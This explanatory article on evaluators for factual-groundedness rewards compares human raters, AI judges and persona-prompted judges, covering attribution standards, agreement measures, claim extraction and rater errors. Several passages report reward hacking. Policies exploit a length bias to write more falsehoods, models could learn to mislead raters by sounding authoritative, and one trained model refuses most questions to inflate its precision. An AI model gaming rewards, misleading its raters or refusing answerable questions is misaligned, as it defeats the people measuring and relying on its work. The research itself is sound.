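# Choosing evaluators for reward signals for factual groundedness: human raters, AI judges and AI judges given a human persona

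## What groundedness is and who can judge it

Groundedness is the degree to which a specified body of evidence supports the statements in a text. The evidence may be a news article that a language model has to summarise, a few web pages returned by a search, or a set of books from the 1890s. Developers can train a model to write grounded text by scoring its answers and adjusting it to produce more of the kind that score highly. To score an answer, an evaluator compares it with the evidence. The evaluator can be a person, a second language model, or a second language model instructed to act as a particular kind of person.

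### Groundedness, factuality and period fit

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines a statement s as attributable to a source P if a "generic hearer" would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, the sentence "According to P, s". In the paper's example, a Wikipedia paragraph gives George Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release of his album *Wonderwall Music* as November 1968. A reader can reasonably affirm that, according to the paragraph, he was 25 at the release, so the statement is attributable even though the reader has to calculate his age. The sentence "He was 25 years old" can't be judged without context that establishes who "he" is and what time the sentence refers to.

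This test doesn't measure whether the paragraph is right. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave the quality of the source to other measures. Factuality is whether a statement is true of the world, whatever evidence the writer had. But according to *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022), some researchers treat the source itself as the "fact", which makes groundedness and factuality the same.

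A statement can be true but ungrounded. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, discuss a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London. One model's summary correctly placed the election in 2016, although the article did not give the year. The same summary got the candidate's name wrong, calling him "Zac Goldwin". Correct additions were rare, as over 90% of the material that summarisers of the time added from outside their source articles was wrong.

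The reverse case, grounded but false, is easy to find in old books. For *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) collected passages from 1905–1914 on subjects that people now understand differently. One was an encyclopedia entry on beri-beri, a nutritional deficiency that writers of that period often explained as a fungal disease. A faithful summary of an entry that gave this explanation would be grounded but false.

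It would also be a good answer from a model writing as if in 1910. Period fit is the degree to which a text written as if at a past date uses only the knowledge, views and language available then. A true statement can still lack period fit. When the same researchers prompted modern models to write as people of 1914, up to a fifth of the outputs, depending on the model, included disclaimers like "in 1914, it is not yet known that...". Such a sentence may well be true, but nobody in 1914 could have written it. A text can also fit its period without being grounded, since a model can invent a letter in perfect Edwardian style with no source for its contents.

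Period fit also covers point of view. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for English-language contexts between 1831 and 1930, includes a question about how central Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, to be answered as the nationalist historian Baman Das Basu might have in 1922. A passage from an 1882 British commission report that credits Macaulay with a decisive role counts as a wrong answer, even though it is authentic period prose.

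Models that do well on groundedness do not necessarily do well on factuality. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested models of late 2025 on both. When the models had to answer from a supplied document, OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2% and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored 62.1%. On factual questions answered from memory, o3 did better, with 57.1% to Claude's 30.6%. A developer who rewards one of these abilities should not assume that the other will also improve.

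### How a verdict becomes training

Researchers call the model in training the policy. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, describe a typical training loop. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt. An AI verifier reads each answer next to retrieved web documents and gives it 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds one. The training algorithm then compares each answer with its siblings:

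advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the policy writes eight answers and two pass. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. The update makes the wording of the passing answers more likely and that of the failing ones less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the scores don't differ, so they provide no training signal. A penalty term keeps the policy close to the model it started from.

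Online reinforcement learning repeats this loop throughout training, with new answers from the current policy each time. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better, which developers usually collect in advance. When Chen and colleagues built such pairs for comparison, they generated eight answers per prompt and kept the two with the widest gap in the share of correct claims, provided their lengths differed by less than 10%. Without this limit, the policy might have learned only to write longer or shorter answers.

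Correct verdicts are not enough to make good training data. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-2 7B, to write biographies and measured the percentage of its claims that were correct. DPO on pairs of the model's own answers, ranked by that measure, raised the percentage from 37.9 to 41.6. They then tried pairs in which the better answer came from a model with access to retrieved documents. Those answers were much more accurate, but training on these pairs lowered the percentage from 35.7 to 23.5. Lin and colleagues suspect that the training taught the model to assert things it did not know.

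The update depends only on the scores, so a defect in the evaluator becomes a defect in the policy. Bias is a consistent tendency for verdicts to favour something other than support, such as length or a familiar style. Drift is a change over time in what the evaluator accepts, or in how well its verdicts fit the policy's current outputs. (Chen and colleagues use "drift" differently, to mean the policy's movement away from its starting point.) Gaming, or reward hacking, means raising the reward without improving what the developers wanted to measure. Lin and colleagues describe bias and gaming together, reporting that standard rewards tend to favour longer and more detailed answers and that a policy that exploits this writes longer claims with more falsehoods.

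### The three evaluators

A human rater is a real person who judges outputs. Raters can be crowd workers, trained annotators or experts in the subject. For their study of summaries, Maynez and colleagues trained fluent English speakers, put them through two pilot rounds, and then had three of them judge each of 2,500 article-summary pairs.

An AI judge is a language model that does the same work from written instructions, sometimes after software has split the answer into individual claims. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), an earlier benchmark in the same series as Cheng and colleagues' suite, fails a whole response if it contains one ungrounded claim. It averages the verdicts of three judge models because models tend to favour their own outputs.

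A persona-prompted judge is an AI judge instructed to act as a particular kind of person, such as a historian or a reader of 1890. There is no clear line between this and an ordinary AI judge. For example, a prompt in *Averaging Bias* (2026) opens by telling the model that it is "a strict faithfulness evaluator", which is a minimal persona. The prompt then gives a rule: a sentence is faithful only if the document directly supports or trivially entails every factual claim in it, and doubtful cases count as unfaithful. The model could apply this rule without the role, but the role alone would leave "strict" open to interpretation. If a judge with such a prompt performs well, its score alone doesn't show which part of the prompt was responsible.

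"Human persona" therefore has two meanings. It can mean a person, real or imagined, whose judgment is the standard. Rashkin and colleagues' generic hearer is a persona in this sense, because their definition bases the verdict on whether that hearer would assent. No such individual exists, so trained annotators with written guidelines stand in for one. "A careful historian would accept this claim" is a criterion of the same kind, and actual historians can confirm or dispute it. "Human persona" can also mean a role written into a model's prompt, such as "You are a careful historian." Experiments are needed to find out how that prompt affects a model's verdicts, since a judge given it could still disagree with every actual historian.

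The policy, which writes the text, can also be given a role. *Chronologic* asks models to answer in roles such as "an American fashion writer in the 1870s". The term "persona-prompted judge" applies only when the evaluator is given a role.

### Defining the standard and applying it

Judging groundedness involves two jobs. Someone has to define what counts as grounded, and a person or an AI has to apply that definition to every output.

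Defining groundedness may take long argument, but people can write the definition down once and revise it when cases go wrong. Applying it to every claim is a much larger job. A modest training run of 1,000 updates, with 64 prompts per update, eight answers per prompt and 20 claims per answer, would produce a little over ten million claims. A rater who needed 30 seconds for each would spend about 85,000 hours on them, or more than forty working years, and online training would have to wait for the results. Chen and colleagues used four copies of a 32-billion-parameter model as their verifier, and even then they chose to check each response whole, partly because checking claim by claim was two to four times slower.

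Existing benchmarks split the work this way. For the image part of their suite, Cheng and colleagues had human annotators list the relevant facts for each question and mark which ones an answer must contain. An automated judge then applied the list. In *Chronologic*, scholars of the period chose the texts and framed the questions, and the reference answers came almost entirely from the period texts. An AI judge compares a model's answers with those references, using a rubric for the harder questions. As a check, Underwood and colleagues asked six people to rank pairs of answers.

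A judge's mistakes in applying a definition show up when people apply the same definition to a sample of the same outputs. Cheng and colleagues made this comparison, and their judge scored a macro F1 of 72.3 on whether answers contained the essential facts and 78.2 on whether they avoided contradictions. (Macro F1 averages performance over the two possible verdicts, counting both misses and false alarms; 100 is perfect.) This check can miss a mistake in the definition itself, because the people and the judge are both following it.

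### Measuring agreement

Comparisons of this kind need a measure of agreement, and the raw percentage flatters the raters. Two people who call nearly everything supported will agree most of the time without reading a word. Cohen's kappa, which James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, describes as one of the earliest and most common measures, subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

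A value of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance, and negative values mean systematic disagreement.

Suppose two raters judge 100 claims, agree on 80 of them, and each call 70 supported. If they labelled at random at those rates, both would say "supported" 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time and "unsupported" 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.58. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.52. A common scale calls values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", but Honda and Ohyama (2020) note in *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* that its inventors admitted the cut-offs were arbitrary. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens found similar figures when three experts judged whether model outputs were plausible for a writer of 1914. Agreement was 79.4% and kappa was 0.554, with "plausible" about twice as common as "not plausible".

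Kappa can be low even when raters mostly agree, if one label dominates. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) had three evaluators classify 57 clinical trials by whether they randomised individuals or communities. Nearly all randomised individuals. Observed agreement was 84%, but kappa was 0.042, with a confidence interval from −1 to 1. They recommend an alternative, Gwet's AC1, which stayed above 0.8 on the same data. AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently, as 2p(1 − p), where p is the average share of items that the raters put under one label.

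Groundedness data often have this shape, since a competent policy writes mostly supported claims. Here is the earlier example again, beside a version in which the raters still agree on 80 claims but each call 90 supported:

| | Each calls 70 supported | Each calls 90 supported |
|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Kappa | 0.52 | −0.11 |
| AC1 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Claims both call unsupported | 20 | 0 |

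AC1 is attractive because it is steadier than kappa, but the bottom row should worry anyone who wants to catch unsupported claims. In the right-hand column, the raters never agree on which claim is unsupported, yet AC1 goes up. Kappa's collapse is useful information for the developer here, even if it looks like a malfunction. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) sensibly argues that the two coefficients measure different things, and that nobody should choose between them after seeing which gives the more favourable result.

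## Deciding what counts as grounded

Two raters can disagree about a claim because one made a mistake or because they were following different rules. Kappa does not distinguish between the two. Developers who compare people with AI judges before writing a standard risk picking the evaluator whose unwritten rules match their own.

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) makes a similar argument about "hallucination", the usual word for false or ungrounded output. Before calling an output a hallucination, people should specify the reference world that determines what is true, which parts of it the model could see, and how to handle conflicting sources. *HalluWorld* (2026) applies this definition to grid puzzles, chess and computer terminals, where the reference world is explicit. For biographies and history essays, which are harder, developers have to decide which unit to judge, which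 evidence to admit, whether relevance counts, what to do with claims that the evidence leaves open, and how to score a refusal to answer.

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* that changing the evidence or the judge moved scores more than any of five published methods for improving factuality did. They trained the same small model with each method and found hardly any significant gain over the untrained model. Their main scoring tool, VeriScore, extracts the verifiable claims from an answer and checks each against ten web search results. Precision is the number of supported claims divided by the total number of claims (S/T).

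### The attribution test

The "according to" test from Rashkin and colleagues is one part of a longer definition, which they call Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A sentence s meets it under four conditions:

1. The system supplies, along with s, some parts P of a body of text or data.
2. A reader can interpret s in its context.
3. The full meaning of s, once someone spells it out, is a statement that needs no context except a time.
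4. The generic hearer would affirm "According to P, s", with s in its spelled-out form.

A question such as "Have you heard that album?" fails the third condition because it doesn't state anything. The time matters for sentences like "George Harrison died over 15 years ago", which was false in 2010 and is true now.

Rashkin and colleagues first had annotators decide, without seeing the source, whether they could interpret the output. This order matters because a reader who has seen the source can work out who an unclear "he" refers to and overlook the ambiguity. The annotators then saw the source and judged whether it fully supported all the information in the output. A misleading phrase or a slightly altered detail was enough to fail the output.

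The fourth condition depends on an imagined hearer, so somebody has to decide what that hearer knows. One of the paper's examples gives the running times of three films, *The Fellowship of the Ring* (178 minutes), *The Two Towers* (179) and *The Return of the King* (201). To judge whether this supports the statement that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes, the hearer has to add three numbers, know that these films make up the trilogy, and assume that all three times refer to the cinema versions. Rashkin and colleagues acknowledge that real annotators' culture and expertise will affect their answers. Their study used a majority vote of five annotators, from a team of nine in Hyderabad, in place of the hearer, and instructed them to assume nothing beyond the text.

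An AI judge needs the same guidance. "According to P" does not specify how much outside knowledge the judge may use, so the standard should specify this. For example, it might allow arithmetic and facts that any adult reader would know, but rule out specialist knowledge.

### One sentence under three standards

Ada Lovelace was an English mathematician who wrote about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. Suppose a model writes:

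*Ada Lovelace, who was born in London in 1815, published notes on the Analytical Engine in 1843 and wrote the first computer program.*

A developer could check its four claims against one supplied document, an open web search or the consensus of historians. Let the supplied document be an invented museum label: "Ada Lovelace was born in London in 1815. In 1843 she published notes on the Analytical Engine, with a table of steps for calculating Bernoulli numbers." (Bernoulli numbers are a sequence of fractions that appears in many mathematical formulas.)

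| Claim | Museum label | Open web search | Consensus of historians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born in London | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Born in 1815 | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Published notes on the Analytical Engine in 1843 | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Wrote the first computer program | Not settled | Supported, if one page is enough | Disputed |

The museum label does not settle whether Lovelace wrote the first program, because it gives no information about earlier programs.

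A web search easily finds support for the claim that Ada Lovelace wrote the first computer program. The Christian Science Monitor's *Ada Lovelace* credits her with "what is today considered the very first computer program", and a post in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, collects statements under the heading "Ada Lovelace was the first programmer". But *The First Computer Program*, in the same magazine, credits Babbage, who sketched 26 programming examples between 1836 and 1841. The one he numbered first, for solving a pair of linear equations, is dated 4 August 1837. A judge that stops at the first supporting page will accept the claim about Lovelace, while one that looks for contradictions may reject it. A standard of "open web search" therefore also needs a rule for conflicting pages.

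Historians disagree about whether Lovelace was the first programmer, so the judge has no consensus to apply. Dorothy Stein, a biographer of Lovelace, argued that she was not. Donald Knuth and Luis Trabb Pardo, whom the magazine's post quotes, credit the Bernoulli routine to Babbage and Lovelace together. Part of the dispute is about wording, since Babbage's programs were sketches and Lovelace's appeared in print. "Published the first computer program" would be easier to defend than "wrote the first computer program".

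The model could also have written that many people credit Lovelace with the first program. Both the web and the historians would support this, although the museum label wouldn't. This wording is more careful but tells the reader less. The standard should specify whether it gets full credit, or the policy may learn to attribute everything to "many people".

Whether the undisputed claims count as grounded also depends on the supplied document. If that document were *The First Computer Program* instead of the museum label, it would contradict the claim about the first program and leave Lovelace's birthplace and birth year unsettled, because the article gives neither.

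### The unit to judge

Suppose the developer uses the museum label and counts unsettled claims as failures. The Lovelace sentence then scores 3/4 if the evaluator judges each claim separately, but fails if the evaluator judges the sentence as a whole.

Judging whole responses is stricter still, especially when they are long. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being supported, an answer with five claims passes 77% of the time and an answer with twenty passes only 36% of the time. The FACTS Grounding benchmark fails a response for one ungrounded claim, and Rashkin and colleagues' annotators also judged whole outputs, although the AIS definition works sentence by sentence. Judging the whole response does preserve context. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of conversations on specialist subjects, judges most answers claim by claim but judges computer code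 whole. An isolated call to a function may look invented when the model defined that function a few lines earlier.

Sentences are easy to separate, but they contain different numbers of claims, and some contain none. The prompt in *Averaging Bias* tells the judge to mark a bare connective such as "In summary," as faithful. This is reasonable for a single sentence, but when scores are averaged, sentences that make no claims can raise the result.

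Scoring individual claims gives the most detail, but a person or tool has to extract them first. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same responses, it returned identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. Differences in extraction can change a score even if every verdict is right. If the extractor treats "born in London in 1815" as one claim, for instance, the Lovelace sentence's score drops from 3/4 to 2/3. VeriScore also extracted bare song titles from an answer about the singer Mindy Smith and labelled them supported. In a biography of Jessie Mae Brown Beavers, it gave credit twice for the claim that she was a community leader.

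Despite these problems, the claim is usually the best unit for training, because scoring each claim shows which part of an answer failed. The standard should include rules for splitting claims and removing duplicates. To compare evaluators, a developer should extract the claims once and give every evaluator the same list. Otherwise, some of the apparent disagreement between evaluators will come from differences in the extracted claims.

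### The evidence to admit

Amatya and colleagues tested how the source of evidence affects measured precision. They used the same verifier to check claims from biographies first against the web and then against the subject's Wikipedia article. Precision was about twenty points lower with Wikipedia for every method that wrote long answers. For the untrained model, it fell from 35.1% to 14.0%.

Wikipedia passages supported only two fifths of the claims that the web had supported, while nearly every claim supported by Wikipedia was also supported by the web. Most of the fall in support therefore came from facts that the retrieved passages did not cover, not from the claims becoming less true. The ranking of the methods also changed. FLAME, the method of Lin and colleagues, scored below the untrained model with web evidence but above it with Wikipedia.

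A narrow body of evidence is easier to inspect and keep fixed, but it penalises true statements that go beyond it. This is fine if the task is to summarise that evidence. If the task is to write about a person from general knowledge, a single encyclopedia article is a poor standard, because it would teach the policy to leave out anything the article omits.

Developers must also decide how much of each source the evaluator reads. Fan and colleagues point out that SAFE, a widely used checking tool, checks claims only against the short snippets that a search engine returns. It can reject a true claim because the supporting passage is deep in a document, or accept a false one because a snippet is ambiguous. Their judge retrieves web pages and PDFs and selects relevant passages from the full text.

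This matters most when the model chooses its own sources. HalluHard has 950 opening questions on law, medicine, research and programming, each with two follow-up questions, and models have to cite sources as they answer. For each claim outside programming, the judge gives a reference verdict, on whether the cited work exists and matches the details in the citation, and a content verdict, on whether the work fully supports the claim. In one example, a model cited a real paper on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and described the set as including "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper actually requires questions whose answers do not change over time.

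Fan and colleagues report these failure rates for models of late 2025 on the research questions:

| Model | Reference fails | Content fails | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | 45.7 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 45.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 45.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 22.5 |

The judge's rules count a claim as failing on content whenever its reference fails, so the difference between the two failure rates is roughly the share of claims that cite a real work which does not fully support them. Web search removed most of GPT-5.2's bad references but barely changed this share, whereas it cut Claude's share by half. Fan and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources explains the gap between the models. GPT more often retrieved research papers, many of them PDFs that the models could not open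 from a link, and Claude relied more on encyclopedic pages.

An evaluator that only checks that sources exist would have given GPT-5.2 with search a failure rate of 6.4%, but over half of the model's claims failed when the judge read the sources. The judge's standard is strict, since it counts partial support or a wrong year in a real citation as failure. Even so, groundedness depends on what a source contains, so checking that it exists can only be a first step.

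### Relevance

An answer can be fully grounded and still be useless. When Amatya and colleagues asked for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer, one of their trained models wrote that garden designers consider soil type when designing gardens. VeriScore labelled this as supported, but it is a filler claim, meaning a supported claim that is irrelevant to the question.

Amatya and colleagues had a language model label the relevance of each claim, then recomputed the scores without the irrelevant ones. Among the methods that wrote long answers, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on general factual instructions. It may have fallen less on biographies because almost any fact about a person's life belongs in one.

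Relevance filters may remove claims that should be kept. VeriScore's designers left SAFE's relevance check out of their own tool because they thought it removed too many verifiable claims, and Amatya and colleagues' human audit suggests that their filter removed some relevant claims. Rashkin and colleagues keep relevance out of AIS for a different reason, which is to measure attribution separately from other qualities.

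The best solution is to give each claim separate labels for support and relevance, which a reward can combine later. If the evaluator gives only one verdict, developers can't tell whether a low score comes from invented facts or from a judge interpreting the question narrowly.

### Claims that the evidence leaves open

Evaluators given the same museum label can reach opposite verdicts on the claim that Lovelace wrote the first program if the label neither supports nor contradicts it. The verifier that Chen and colleagues used would pass the claim because it fails an answer only when it finds a contradiction. VeriScore would fail it because it marks unsupported claims the same way as false ones. The *Averaging Bias* prompt would also fail it because it marks doubtful sentences "not faithful" by default.

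Amatya and colleagues gave their human annotators a third label, "Cannot tell from evidence", for cases where the evidence is vague, cut off, about something else or covers only part of the claim, or where sources conflict. Evidence about a different person with the same name counts neither for nor against the claim. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) separates ambiguous sentences from "Out-Dependent" ones, which readers can verify only by combining the document with outside knowledge. Annotators who choose "Out-Dependent" must cite a reliable external page. They could give this label to a sentence stating the running time of the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy if they don't accept the list of films as common knowledge.

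A reward must also assign a score to claims that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts. If groundedness means support from the evidence, these claims are not grounded and should not earn credit. Giving credit to every claim that nothing contradicts would also reward obscure fabrications, because no source is likely to mention them.

But the evaluator should still record the third label. A rise in contradictions suggests that the policy is making errors, while a rise in unsettled claims may mean that the evidence is thin or the search is poor. Broken links are different from both because they provide no evidence about the claim. Under Fan and colleagues' rules for legal citations, if the judge can't open a page, the verdict is "N/A" and the claim does not count as a hallucination.

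### Refusals and empty answers

Sometimes the evidence doesn't contain the answer, and a grounded model should say so. If a user supplies the museum label and asks when Lovelace died, the model should reply that the label doesn't give the date. A standard that rewards only positive statements would penalize this reply.

Precision is undefined for an answer with no claims, because it divides zero by zero. Amatya and colleagues score such answers as zero. One of the training methods, FAITH, produced mostly one-word answers, and its precision on general instructions was 0.101 with these zeros included and 0.781 without them.

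Leaving out refusals can be just as misleading. On 500 SimpleQA questions, a released model trained with another method, KnowRL, scored 5.71% against 2.00% for its base model, counting only the questions each model attempted. The base model refused 10.2% of the questions and answered nine of the remaining 449 correctly. The trained model refused 93.0% and answered two of the remaining 35 correctly. Few users would call that an improvement, despite the higher score. The standard should require the refusal rate beside the score, and it should separate refusals where the evidence contained the answer from those where it didn't.

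Precision also favours short answers, so some developers combine it with a measure of how much the model wrote. Amatya and colleagues use recall, the number of supported claims divided by a target K, capped at 1. VeriScore usually sets K to the median number of claims among the models being compared, so adding or removing a model can change every model's score. For the same biographies, the untrained model's combined score was 0.442 at K = 5 and 0.331 at K = 29. A developer who wants a stable reward should fix K in advance.

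Even simple labels require judgment. Amatya and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, as correct, incorrect or not attempted. When gpt-oss-120b graded the same answers, up to a third of the labels changed. The untrained model's accuracy rose only from 41.6% to 46.6%, so many of the changes must have cancelled out or had no effect on accuracy. Errors in individual labels still matter when the average is stable, because training uses the individual labels.

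## People as evaluators

Human raters can't label outputs as fast as a training run produces them. At $25 an hour, labelling every claim in the modest example run described earlier would cost over $2 million, or over $6 million with three labels per claim. Developers who want human judgment in the reward therefore collect human verdicts on a sample of outputs and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those verdicts. The reward model then scores everything the policy writes.

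### From ratings to a reward

Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, used this method to train GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. GopherCite answers a question and supports its answer with a passage copied word for word from a web page.

Raters saw a question with two candidate answers and their quotations. They marked whether each answer was "plausible", meaning a reasonable reply in conversation, and whether it was "supported". An answer counted as supported if the quotation convinced the rater that the whole answer was true. It did not count as supported if the rater needed more information or knew that the answer was false. The rule about answers known to be false mixes factuality into groundedness, since a false answer that its source states would pass the "according to" test.

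Raters then chose the better answer. If only one answer was both plausible and supported, they were instructed to prefer it. Otherwise, they could favour an answer that was more helpful, had shorter evidence or used more natural English.

The raters were crowd workers in the UK with English as a first language and a university degree. In the first round of recruitment, 100 of them rated 20 comparisons that the researchers had already rated, and the 24 who met the 85% threshold for agreement with the researchers joined a permanent pool. Further rounds brought the pool to 113 people, who supplied all the training labels. This kind of screening makes labels more consistent by selecting people who interpret the standard as the researchers do, so their agreement is not independent evidence that the interpretation is right.

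For evaluation, at least three people rated each answer and the majority decided. If three raters are each right 80% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, their majority is right about 90% of the time. But voting doesn't help with errors that most people miss. If each rater has a 10% chance of noticing a mistake, a majority of three catches it only 3% of the time.

An alternative to voting is adjudication, where someone with more time or knowledge decides the difficult cases. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), on hallucinations in medical text, collected initial labels from a group that included medical students and AI researchers, and recruited general practitioners as adjudicators.

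Menick and colleagues fitted their reward model, which had seven billion parameters, to 33,242 rated pairs. A reward model of this kind gives each answer a score r. The difference between two scores determines the predicted probability that a rater will prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If answer A scores one point higher than answer B, the reward model predicts that 73% of raters would choose A. Training adjusts the scores to fit the choices raters made, and a tie pulls the two scores together. GopherCite's reward model also learned to predict whether raters would call an answer both supported and plausible. Both the raters and the model received each quotation without the rest of the page, so neither could detect when a quotation was misleading out of context.

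The policy then learned to raise the predicted score. If the raters share a bias, the reward model learns it as part of the standard and adds its own prediction errors.

### What GopherCite gained

On 115 factual questions that people had typed into Google, raters judged 80% of the best system's answers both supported and plausible. Reference answers with evidence chosen by people scored 83.5%. The best system scored 67% on 121 questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations.

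These systems generated many answers and kept the one the reward model scored highest. When the model gave only one answer, reinforcement learning raised the share from 50.4% to 60.9% on the factual questions and from 36.4% to 46.3% on the explanations. Each figure has a margin of error of about seven points, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

The reward model also helped GopherCite decide when not to answer. When it attempted only the 70% of questions with the highest predicted scores, over 90% of its factual answers and over 80% of its explanations passed.

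Support was a poor guide to truth on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite misconceptions. Raters found 59.3% of the answers supported and plausible, but when they compared the same answers with the dataset's lists of correct and incorrect ones, they found only 22.2% truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the model answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. It also answered that firemen burn houses containing controversial books, citing a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*.

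The raters' comments suggest they knew these answers weren't literally true. Menick and colleagues had told them to reject answers they knew to be false, but the training data had not dealt with fiction or slogans. The task also made honest answers harder to give, because the model must quote something and there may be no web page stating that Red Bull doesn't make people grow wings.

### The case for human raters

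People can check evidence that the system never retrieved. A rater can open the page behind a quotation, look for a second source, consult a printed book or write to an archive. Menick and colleagues deliberately gave up this advantage by hiding the web addresses and telling raters to use only the information on the screen. This keeps the task quick and close to measuring groundedness, but it also means that raters do much the same reading task as an AI judge.

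Experts also know which evidence to look for. A historian of computing who reads that Ada Lovelace wrote the first computer program would know to check the dates of Babbage's sketches, while a rater who sees only the museum label would have no reason to check them.

The strongest argument for using people is that someone has to decide cases the standard doesn't cover, such as whether "the first computer program" means the first one sketched or the first one published. An AI judge can apply either meaning, but its choice doesn't settle which one the developers should use. The people responsible for the standard can settle that, and scholars of the subject can tell them what each choice would imply.

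*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) describes a procedure for labelling text in which experts help clarify ambiguous label definitions. An expert answers targeted questions about real examples, and a language model uses the answers to rewrite the definition. The prompt tells the model to take rules only from the expert's answers and to leave open any point the expert hasn't settled. With this procedure, a few hours of expert time can improve thousands of verdicts.

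None of this means that experts, or anyone else, will apply the finished definition accurately.

### Errors that raters make

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether an answer's tone affects how many errors people find in it. They told language models to respond cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. Crowd workers, who didn't see these instructions, marked errors in the outputs and could use Google or Wikipedia to check facts. The researchers labelled 300 outputs themselves to estimate the true error rates.

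The table shows the share of outputs in which each group found an error. "Misstates the request" means that the answer changes or misrepresents information in the prompt.

| Tone | Factual error, crowd | Factual error, researchers | Misstates the request, crowd | Misstates the request, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
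| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

The authoritative answers contained the most errors by the researchers' count, but the crowd found fewer errors in them than in any other answers. The last two columns are directly relevant to groundedness because some prompts asked for a summary of a supplied news article. A summary that misstates its article is ungrounded, and the rater had the article on the screen.

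The sample had only 300 outputs, so the differences between tones are uncertain, and Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their own labels aren't strictly unbiased. Taking the most common label from several raters may also have hidden some errors that only one rater noticed. Still, a reward based on the crowd's labels would have favoured the authoritative answers, so a policy trained on it could learn to mislead its raters by sounding sure.

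Hosking and colleagues found preliminary evidence that training on human preferences makes models sound more assertive. Llama 2, which Meta trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers people rated equally good, but the models also differed in other ways.

In another test, raters saw answers written for a different prompt. The mismatch made the answers irrelevant but added no factual errors. Raters still reported more factual errors in them, probably because a bad first impression affected their other judgments. Labeling support and relevance separately is still worthwhile, but raters may not keep the two apart. A developer could reduce this problem by having different people judge each one.

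A well-known comparison from 2024 favoured an automatic checker over crowd workers. In *Long-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Yang and colleagues ran SAFE, the tool that checks claims against search snippets, on about 16,000 biographical claims that crowd workers had already labelled. SAFE and the crowd agreed on 72% of them. The researchers then examined 100 of the disputed claims and judged SAFE right on 76 and the crowd right on 19. SAFE also cost less than a twentieth as much as the crowd workers.

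If both were right whenever they agreed, these figures would make SAFE about 93% accurate and the crowd about 77%. But SAFE's own designers adjudicated the disagreements, and they used the whole internet, as SAFE did, while the crowd workers had used Wikipedia. Amatya and colleagues found that switching between Wikipedia and the web can change precision by twenty points for the same text, so some of the crowd's apparent errors may have been correct verdicts on narrower evidence. The comparison is good evidence that a cheap tool could replace this particular crowd for this job, but weaker evidence about how carefully the crowd worked.

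Experts make mistakes too. *DeepFact* (2026) tested them on claims from long AI-written research reports. Verifying such a claim can mean reading several long sources. Working alone, the experts were right on only 60.8% of the claims with known answers, although they reported high confidence. Their accuracy rose when they audited an AI agent's verdicts and reasons, and rose further with stronger agents. They often rejected the agent's wrong suggestions and accepted its correct ones.

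Having experts label with an agent's help is a good way to build a set of reliable labels, but those labels are a poor test of the agent because they are no longer independent of it. Developers who also want to test the agent should have experts record their own verdicts before seeing the agent's.

*NewsBench* (2026), which evaluates news reporting by AI systems, also found low agreement among experts on whether claims were factual. Its AI judge tended to reject too many claims. But when senior fact-checkers reviewed over 200 claims that the judge had marked false and the experts had marked true, 60% were either correctly flagged or ambiguous in a way that mattered. One claim, for example, was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. A reader who knows the subject may mentally correct "all" to "most".

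### Crowd workers, trained annotators and experts

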